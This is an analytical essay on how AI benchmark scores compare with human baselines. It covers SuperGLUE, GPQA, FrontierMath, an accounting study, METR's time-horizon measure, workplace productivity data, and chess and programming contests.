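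On almost all SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a sample of the questions that the systems answered. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the sample was 100 questions, or about 3% of the test. People scored 89.0%, and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the standard error of the human score is about 3.1 points, so the system's 3.4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

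Reported pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. The lowest rate was for ReCoRD, a reading task on which the best system scored 4.7 points above people, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the gap. On most tasks, the people tested were crowdworkers, who do small jobs online. SQuAD's instructions asked them to spend about a minute or less on each question, so few would have had much reason to reread a passage.

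The human scores on different tasks also measured different things. Most came from a majority vote, but for one vocabulary task the testers averaged individual scores. The first version of SQuAD treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the other workers' as the answer key, so a person could lose marks by choosing a slightly different phrase.

Some answer keys contained errors. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the recorded answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is yes, so a careful reader would be marked wrong.

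Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding, but that the tests also could not show that people were still better. They recommended publishing every participant's answers so that readers could work out the average, the best individual's score and the majority vote themselves, instead of relying on whichever one the testers chose.

Similar faults persisted after the field moved on to harder tests. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew on how psychology, economics and political science compare groups of people to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They applied it to 115 baselines from evaluations of AI models and found most of the comparisons not very trustworthy. Many studies had tested too few people, or had in effect given the people and the models different tasks. *From Human-Level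 AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, also lists two other common faults, recruiting whoever is easy to get and reporting a human score without its margin of error.

People and AI systems can be given the same questions and still face different tasks. Burnell and colleagues would also match the instructions, any worked examples, the answer format and access to outside tools. This is a sensible default, but identical tools can still favour one side. A search engine, for example, is of little use to a person who has one minute per question.

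### Specialists and skilled outsiders

Few tests have human scores for both specialists and capable non-specialists. The best known of these is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), released in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, people with doctorates in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they could search the web for more than half an hour.

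Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. If people guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, a score of $s$ means they know $(s - 0.25)/0.75$ of the answers. That is 12% for the outsiders and 53% for the specialists. On these questions, clever outsiders with a search engine scored much closer to random guessing than to the specialists.

This makes GPQA unusually good for testing whether a model is only a competent generalist. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of the hardest questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 93.7%. On such questions, these models score far above skilled outsiders and clearly above the average specialist. They also answer questions in all three sciences, whereas each specialist was tested only in their own.

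The models' lead over specialists depends on which human score one uses. Artificial Analysis gives 65% as the experts' score on Diamond, while Romero and colleagues give about 70%. LabIndex, a site that collects benchmark results, attributes the 65% to the full set and gives 81.3% for Diamond. Astra's lead is therefore 31, 26 or 15 points, respectively. Experts could find Diamond easier than the full set even if outsiders find it harder, because selecting questions for quality tends to drop those on which experts disagreed with the answer key.

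Carelessness also affects the gap. Excluding mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards raises their score from 65% to 74%, so up to nine points were lost to slips rather than lack of knowledge. With more time or a colleague to check the work, a specialist might have avoided many of them.

The GPQA Diamond test can't show much more about current models. LabIndex cites Epoch AI's estimate that flawed questions limit the highest valid score to about 95%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* says the company no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. There is no published score for the best specialist in each field, who might get nearly all the questions right.

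### One contest, several human scores

Epoch AI held a contest in 2025 to find out how people do on FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. About forty people met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some had or were working towards doctorates in mathematics, and others were undergraduates with strong competition records. They formed eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. Epoch paid most participants $150 each, and the winning team received $1,000.

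The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams solved between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the best models on FrontierMath at the time, solved five problems, or 22%. Between them, the eight teams solved eight problems, or about 35%, including all five that o4-mini solved.

The average team score underestimates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. But counting every problem that any team solved gives people up to eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one. Epoch therefore put human performance in the contest at 20% to 30%. The model's 22% is within that range, though with only 23 problems, one more correct answer would have raised its score by more than four points.

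Epoch then estimated how the teams would have done on the whole benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of FrontierMath, so Epoch gave the easier problems more weight.

| | Contest problems | Reweighted to the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| At least one of eight teams | about 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 22% | about 37% |

The last row gives a reason to doubt the reweighted figures. Epoch had already tested o4-mini on the full benchmark, where it scored 19%, about half of what the reweighting predicts. The contest's easier problems were probably easier than others of the same grade. If so, the human estimates of 30% and 52% are also too high.

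The choice of problems also favoured the humans. Epoch wanted to compare reasoning, so it picked problems that needed little background or suited the specialists who had signed up. Epoch thought models were very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark, which covers far more fields than any one person knows. Whether a model counts as superhuman or only level with a good team can therefore depend on whether broad knowledge is included in the comparison.

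Even a team of ideal specialists would probably have run out of time. Five people working for 4.5 hours have 22.5 hours between them, or about one hour per problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours.

Models have since improved, as their scores on Tier 4 show. This is a later set of still harder problems, none of which were in the contest. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, one of the leading models of 2025, solved six of the 48 problems (13%) in one run and eight (17%) over two runs. On a corrected version from June 2026, OpenAI reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Later in September, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. That brings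 the pooled score of all models, the counterpart to the 35% for all teams, to 100%.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, which could have given its models an advantage. But access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5 Pro, which solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch had kept back (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%).

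Epoch's correction fixed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, so the contest scores and the 2026 scores come from different versions as well as different tiers. These differences hardly matter when comparing Astra with the contest teams. The teams solved about a fifth of an easier set, and it is very unlikely that they would have come near 98% on Tier 4 in an afternoon. Astra is clearly better than the teams were under those conditions.

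It is less clear how Astra compares with the best mathematician in each field, given as much time as they need. The hardest problems take these mathematicians several days. If Tier 4 problems took three days on average, one attempt at each of the 43 would take 129 working days and require specialists in many fields.

### Twelve accountants

Mercor, a company that recruits experts and sells evaluation data, ran a smaller comparison on office work. For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), it hired 12 licensed accountants who averaged about five and a half years' experience. Each worked through four realistic cases of closing a company's books at the end of a month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

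The accountants scored 37% on average, and their results on individual cases ranged from zero to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in less than ten minutes. Mercor estimated that each requirement met cost $0.21 for the model and $10.35 for the accountants, based on the profession's median US wage. OpenAI's o3 had passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%.

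Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but it couldn't because the model's scores were already perfect. It had adapted the cases from a benchmark designed to make models fail, so they contained many easily missed details that affected later figures. This kind of scoring magnifies small differences in care. Suppose a case has ten steps and any slip makes the final figure wrong. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time reaches the correct figure in 35% of cases ($0.9^{10}$), while someone who gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so in 99%. People who score 37% may therefore be doing most of the work correctly.

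In an office, a colleague might catch the slip, but the accountants in the study had no one to ask and didn't know the company. Barton points out that the cases also left out work such as talking to clients. The result is good evidence that Opus 5 is faster and more accurate than typical accountants at long, well-specified searches through files, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the job.

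It is debatable whether the participants were junior accountants, as Barton calls them. All had licences and several years' experience, and their average score was between the 30% the case writers had expected from a junior accountant and the 55% they had expected from a mid-level one.

Mercor's commercial interest matters more for Barton's conclusion than for the scores. Barton argues that the best benchmarks should now test work that used to be impossible or too expensive. The argument may be right, but Mercor sells evaluation data and would benefit if developers agreed.

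Opus 5 also beat the best of the 12, but the best of 12 is not the best in the profession. If Mercor had drawn them at random, the chance of including at least one member of the top 1% would have been

$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11\%$$

The best of 12 random accountants would typically be better than about 94% of the profession. A random sample would need 69 accountants to have an even chance of including someone from the top 1%, and 299 to have a 95% chance. Mercor's participants also agreed to do test cases for pay, which the most sought-after accountants are probably less likely to do. The study can therefore show that a model is better than typical practitioners, but not that it is better than the best ones.

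After testing 299 accountants, the testers would still have to give the top scorers a second set of cases. With only four cases each in the first set, some fairly good accountants would miss nothing by luck and score the same as outstanding ones.

### When the best people are hard to get

Top experts are scarce, busy and expensive. A researcher who insisted on testing the ten best people in a field might never finish the study, or might finish it only after the model was out of date. Researchers therefore have good reason to accept a less expert comparison group, provided that they make a correspondingly weaker claim.

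One way to get more from the experts a study can recruit is to pay them to prepare. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems decide which experiments to run, and compares them with 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before seeing the task in detail. The researchers then had the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems, but had to design the experiments and interpret the results themselves.

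At least two researchers tried each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The better of two people drawn at random from a group would typically rank at about the 71st percentile, which is modestly above average, and this group was already strong. For a fair comparison, the AI system's score should come from the same number of attempts.

Another way is to give people questions from their own subfields. This was done in *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental results in biology, chemistry and physics. About three-quarters of the people had doctorates. None had helped to write the questions, so they couldn't know the answers in advance. They answered each question twice, the second time with background information that the models also received. Comparing the two scores shows how much of a low human score is due to missing facts.

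Such measures make a specialist's score more trustworthy, but they don't recruit better specialists. In a few fields, researchers can use public records to find the best people without testing hundreds. Declerck and colleagues give the examples of the computer Deep Blue, which played the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and IBM's Watson, which played two of the most successful contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Most kinds of work, including accountancy, have no such records.

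Romero and colleagues propose estimating the rare levels of ability instead of recruiting people who have them. Their scale gives a task the level

$$L = -\log_B p$$

where $p$ is the share of the world's population that would succeed at it. If the base $B$ is 10, one person in ten can do a task at level 1 and one in a thousand can do a task at level 3. They start from the results of existing school and reasoning tests and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done, given differences in age, education and language. In checks on groups with known scores, the best versions of this method had small errors. By their estimates, current models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

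The method is promising for comparing a model with the general public because it uses data from far more people than any AI laboratory is likely to recruit. It is much less convincing for the hardest tasks. Only one person in 100,000 could do a level 5 task, and school tests contain hardly any such tasks because almost every pupil would fail them. The estimate for that level therefore depends on a language model's predictions of what exceptional people can do, and the data include very few such people to correct those predictions.

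## Long tasks and output at work

Another way to compare people and models on one scale is to rank tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR, whose 2025 trial found that programmers misjudged their own speed, ranks tasks this way and reports the task length at which a model fails about half the time. This *time horizon* is now one of the best-known measures of AI progress. It is good evidence of how much work a model can finish without help, but a model can have a long horizon without doing anything better than a person would.

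### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software, that each come with a scoring rule. It has skilled people attempt them and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. (The average is geometric, so one very slow person doesn't dominate it.) A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve that describes how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

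$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

$t$ is the time the task takes a human, and the slope $\beta$ sets how sharply the chance of success falls each time $t$ doubles. At $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Suppose such a model has a slope of 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The task therefore has to be $1.39/0.6 \approx 2.31$ doublings shorter than 27 hours:

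$$\frac{27}{2^{2.31}} \approx 5.4 \text{ hours}$$

On the same curve, the model succeeds 90% of the time on tasks of about two hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about eight minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, which are harder to design and time.

### What a 27-hour horizon leaves open

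Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often mean that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The 27-hour figure doesn't support that claim. It measures how long the task takes people, and the model may finish in minutes. The model also doesn't outperform a person who works for 27 hours, because the people whose times set the length all finished the task, while the model fails half the time. An employer who gave it ten such tasks would get back about five done properly, and would still have to find out which ones they were.

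Length is also only a rough guide to difficulty. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long projects tend to break into shorter pieces. An hour spent tracking down one bug is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project can usually be split among them. If that holds in general, a system that reliably does two-week tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly might itself take two months.

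A competent system that never tires or loses its place could therefore have a very long time horizon. For example, copying 50,000 handwritten index cards into a database takes a person months, though no single card is difficult. Time horizons can also miss superior ability. If only one engineer in the world can work out why a program fails, and does so in an hour, the problem counts as a one-hour task.

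METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when someone judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

### How long the tasks take people

The horizon depends on the human times, and these are least well measured for the long tasks that matter most for current models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the other 26.

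The reason is mostly cost. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, or $480,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its 2025 trial. Failed attempts would add to that total because they don't supply a time.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to include uncertainty in the human times. The time it takes the best models' horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because people who succeed are presumably faster than those who fail, so their average time understates how long a task takes most people. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor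 of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

The doubling time may also be biased, though ErnestScribbler could not test this. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look too short, and progress would look slower than it is. Still, the speed of progress seems much better established than any model's position on the human scale, and a comparison with people depends on that position.

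The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. When METR moved to the expanded collection, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of these models had changed. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, compared with 5 hours and 20 minutes on the new tasks. An earlier criticism, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that METR had only six tasks lasting two to four hours, and that most came from cybersecurity contests. A developer could have lengthened its model's horizon just by training on such contests.

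Multiplying human time by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

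### Where the human and model curves cross

People fail long tasks too, and METR recorded their failures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes fitting a curve to the people's results as well and finding the task length at which the two curves cross. The model is more reliable than the people METR tested on tasks shorter than that, and less reliable on longer ones. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, but its curve crossed the human one at 4.5 hours.

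This measure is more useful than the 50% horizon because it compares the model with a reference group instead of a fixed pass rate. Over the same period, it doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon.

Some of that speed comes from the geometry of the curves. Suppose people succeed half the time on two-hour tasks and their curve has a slope of 0.4. They would then succeed on about 23% of 16-hour tasks, close to the 22% that the proposal derives from METR's data. If a model with horizon $h$ has a slope of 0.6, the curves cross at a length $t^*$ given by

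$$\log_2 t^* = \frac{0.6\log_2 h - 0.4\log_2 2}{0.6 - 0.4}$$

The curve for a model with a three-hour horizon crosses the human curve at just under 7 hours, and the curve for a model with a four-hour horizon crosses it at 16 hours. With a 27-hour horizon, the curves cross at about 4,900 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, where both the model and the people would succeed about 1% of the time. METR has never timed anyone on a task that long, so this result is an artefact of extending both curves far beyond the data. If the slopes become equal, the curves no longer cross, and a model with the longer horizon is ahead at every task length.

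The proposal projected that this would happen around September 2026. METR has given its human success rates little weight because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Someone who gave up on a 12-hour task after three hours counts as a failure, just like someone who couldn't have done it in a month. The proposal argues that imperfect human data is still better than a 50% threshold unrelated to human performance. It also projects a later date of December 2026 if motivated people would succeed on half of 16-hour tasks, and April 2027 if they would succeed on 80%.

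Comparing the reliability of models and people seems right in principle. But these contractors had little reason to persist, so a model may surpass them only because it is more persistent. A fairer test would pay people well for finishing.

### When the tasks run out

Cotra's forecasts show how quickly the measure became uncertain. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after its predecessor and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra's guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

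The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate it would take nearly 16 months to grow from the bottom of the interval to the top.

The interval is so wide because the test had few tasks that were too hard for the model. By Cotra's count, METR's collection had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 19 take 16 hours and that the slope is again 0.6. A model with a 27-hour horizon should solve about 11.6 of them in one attempt each, and a model with a 60-hour horizon about 14.4. Luck typically moves such a count by two in either direction, so it would be hard to tell the two models apart by their scores. Earlier models' horizons could be estimated much more precisely because those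 models failed many tasks of medium length.

Choices in the analysis also matter more in this range. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of older models.

Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally and put more weight on what agents had done. Besides the 14 long tasks, agents had produced a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run). Both were imperfect, but people would have needed weeks or months to build them. Both projects had unusually precise specifications, though, and Cotra expected agents to have longer time horizons on such projects than on METR's tasks.

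METR got the 27 hours it reported in November on new and harder tasks, while Cotra's revised forecast was about tasks like the old ones. So although the figure looks closer to Cotra's January forecast, the revised one may well have been right, but the old tasks can no longer show whether it was.

### METR's update of November 2026

For the update, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended work and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the old ones. They find that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, a rate that would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

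| Date | Model | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour | 7 months (since 2019) |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours (interval 2.8 to 12) | 4.3 months (since 2023) |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66) | not given |
| November 2026 | best public models, on harder tasks | up to 27 hours | 3.6 months |

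The rows come from different collections of tasks and different periods, so the doubling times can't show by themselves how much progress has accelerated.

The update also compares models directly with skilled people, which is more relevant than the horizon to whether models are better than people. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the people it tested. Optimisation tasks are particularly informative because they have no perfect score. A program that runs in four minutes might be made to run in three, so a model that is better than every participant can outscore them all. These results are strong evidence of expert level on this kind of work. As with Mercor's accountants, they don't show that the models would beat the best people in the field, whom METR may not have tested.

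The models did worse where the work depended on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

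These abilities are improving, although from a low level. METR described models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". That is a little hard to reconcile with the verdict that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can pass the bar and still not be worth running. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

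The gap probably comes from how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. This works well when a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm and people may disagree about it even then. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

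METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The current evidence therefore fits a system that performs at expert level or above on verifiable software tasks, but at best roughly at the level of a barely acceptable colleague when it has to decide what is worth measuring.

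### Shorter horizons inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how well their models do on tasks from their own staff, and the results are much less impressive than METR's chart would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these results with an extrapolation of METR's chart that uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the horizons on real work at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

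The ratio of 133 overstates the distance from METR's measurement because METR's 27-hour horizon is for 50% success. With the slope assumed above, the 80% horizon is 5.4 hours, which is still 27 times OpenAI's figure.

Naam concludes that real work is far messier than the tests and that models are much less capable at it. One objection Naam discusses is that some of the tasks may be impossible. An 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to such failures, which are unrelated to task length. Suppose a model has a 27-hour horizon on sound tasks, but 19% of what employees ask for is bound to fail, perhaps because the request is unclear or the agent lacks access to a file. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model must succeed on $0.80/0.81$, or almost 99%, of the sound ones. On the same curve, it reaches that rate only on tasks of about ten minutes. If 20% were bound to fail, it would have no 80% horizon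 at all.

So the same model could have a horizon of five hours on METR's tasks and ten minutes in the office. The office figure could still be right, because a good employee would notice an unclear request and ask about it, and a model that doesn't is worse at the job. But the model need not be thirty times worse at programming for the figures to differ this much. Horizons measured at a 50% success rate, and human colleagues' results on the same requests, would help show why the figures differ.

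### Two models on one task

One can measure how much a model helps people instead of scoring its work alone. METR's trials of programmers had difficulty measuring this because many participants no longer wanted to work without AI. METR also found that some participants chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents to help, preferring those that AI does well, and that the study was probably missing the most active users.

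METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids both problems. Every participant got the same task and a randomly assigned AI model, either Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training, run as fast as possible. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

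Participants in this design don't have to give up AI and can't hold back the tasks that suit it. However, the result comes from a pilot with a single task, making a script faster, which is the kind of checkable work that models do best. The speed-up could be much smaller on a task such as deciding which experiment to run.

The speed-up of 1.8 is relative to Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as they were with no AI, the total speed-up would be 3.6. If it slowed them down by a fifth, the total would be about 1.5. A speed-up of 1.8 also doesn't require a superhuman assistant, since a second competent engineer might achieve as much.

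### Code written and software released

Two larger studies from 2026 look at what programmers produce in their ordinary jobs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

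The share of changes that were reversed stayed steady, which is good evidence that the extra code wasn't simply worse. It is not conclusive, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and reviewers with twice as much to read may notice fewer faults. The firm's order to double output also complicates the result, because developers who know about it can split one change into two, with or without AI.

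Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked AI's effect on software work from writing code to releasing it. MIT Sloan reports their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple bottleneck could produce numbers like these. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest (deciding what to build, reviewing, testing, getting approval) takes as long as before. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, the number of releases grows by a factor of

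$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.30$$

This calculation shows that the two figures are compatible. It doesn't prove that a bottleneck is the cause, because the 36% was chosen to fit and more coding activity is not quite the same as faster coding. On the same assumptions, a system that wrote perfect code instantly would raise releases by only 56%.

### Would superhuman ability show in output?

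Sceptics can argue from these figures that the models are useful assistants whose benchmark scores overstate what they can do. If a system could outperform the best programmers at a fraction of their cost, companies would have every reason to use it, and the world should be getting much more software, or much better software. But releases have risen modestly, and downloads haven't kept up.

The usual reply is that other things limit output, since people have to review the code, companies have to reorganise, and customers have to want the result. The calculation above supports this reply for programming itself. A large improvement in one part of a job can nearly disappear in the total, much as a large difference between two systems can nearly disappear when most voters guess. Downloads are an especially poor measure, because having more applications doesn't give people more hours to use them.

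But the reply works much better for narrow superiority than for general superiority. Review and product planning are cognitive tasks too. A system that was better than the best people at most such tasks could review the code and decide what to build, and those steps would soon stop delaying the work. If they still delay it, either the system isn't good enough at them or people don't yet trust it with them. A bank may insist that a person approve every change to its payment software however good the machine is, so adoption can be slow even when the system is superior. But slow adoption becomes a weaker explanation the longer the delays last, especially at companies eager to hand over the work.

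AI developers are an obvious place to look for effects on output, since they have the newest models and use them readily. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation in which METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

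The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data includes other companies' models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion. Even so, the estimate is some evidence that output rises where a company has organised its work around AI, at least when a benchmark can score that output.

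The speed-up is not evidence that the models are better than Anthropic's best researchers. A company would probably also speed up if it could suddenly hire several thousand additional competent engineers who worked through the night for a few dollars an hour.

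## Contests and forecasts decided by the outcome

Higher output at work can come from many competent workers as easily as from one outstanding one. A contest against the best people separates these cases better, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work. The result might be which player gives checkmate, whether a program passes its hidden tests, where a storm comes ashore, or whether a donor gives money. Spectators can tell who won even if they could never have found the winning move and might have voted against it.

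But outcomes also depend on luck. The weaker side can win one game or get one forecast right, so a comparison needs many outcomes, and the number needed grows quickly as the two sides get closer in ability.

### Chess

In 1996, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2. In the rematch of May 1997, an improved Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. Six games are very few for judging which player is stronger. If two players are equally strong and draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Many people nonetheless took the rematch as the moment when machines overtook humans at chess.

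Later matches removed the doubt. In 2002 and 2003, Kasparov and the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew matches against commercial programs. In 2006, Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 while examining about 8 million positions a second. Deep Blue had examined about 200 million, so better software had more than made up for slower hardware. Programs then began to give people a head start. In 2016, the program Komodo won a four-game match against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, despite a handicap in each game, such as a missing pawn.

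No other claim of superhuman ability is as secure, and few are as narrow. Deep Blue couldn't even play draughts.

### Programming and mathematics contests

Language models can enter many kinds of contest. In 2025 and 2026, they went from narrowly losing to the best human programmers to beating them.

| Contest | People | Time people had | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
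| AtCoder optimisation final, 2025 | 12 invited programmers | 10 hours | 2nd place | 1st place |
| Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 2025 | students under 20 | 9 hours over two days | 35 of 42 points | 42 (five people) |
| Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), 2025 | 330 school students | 10 hours over two days | 6th place | 1st place |
| Collegiate programming finals (ICPC), 2025 | 139 teams of three | 5 hours | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
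| AtCoder optimisation final, 2026 | invited programmers | two days | 1st place | 2nd place |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 12 invited programmers | 7 hours | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| IMO, 2026 | 666 students under 20 | 9 hours over two days | 42 of 42 points | 42 (seven people) |
| IOI, 2026 | school students | 10 hours over two days | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 points |

The finals run by AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, are the most demanding of these comparisons because the opponents are among the best competitive programmers of any age. In the optimisation final, everyone works on one open-ended problem and the best score wins. Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, narrowly beat OpenAI's system in 2025 (heise online, *AI loses in coding duel*, 2025). A year later the organisers chose a problem they thought would favour people, but OpenAI's system won easily.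 Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026).

The problems in the algorithm final have exact solutions. OpenAI's system solved all five, although the hardest two took it hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that no person solved problems C or E. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists the points for each problem, and the runner-up's 4,300 equals the combined value of A, B and D. The system solved C, worth 1,500 points, quickly, but took about three hours to solve D, worth 2,500, which at least one person also solved. So the problems that were hardest for the finalists were not all hard for the system. OpenAI sponsored the event. Its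 system had no internet access, but it had additional computing power to try more ideas during the contest. An OpenAI researcher compared the underlying model to GPT-5.6, which went on general release that week.

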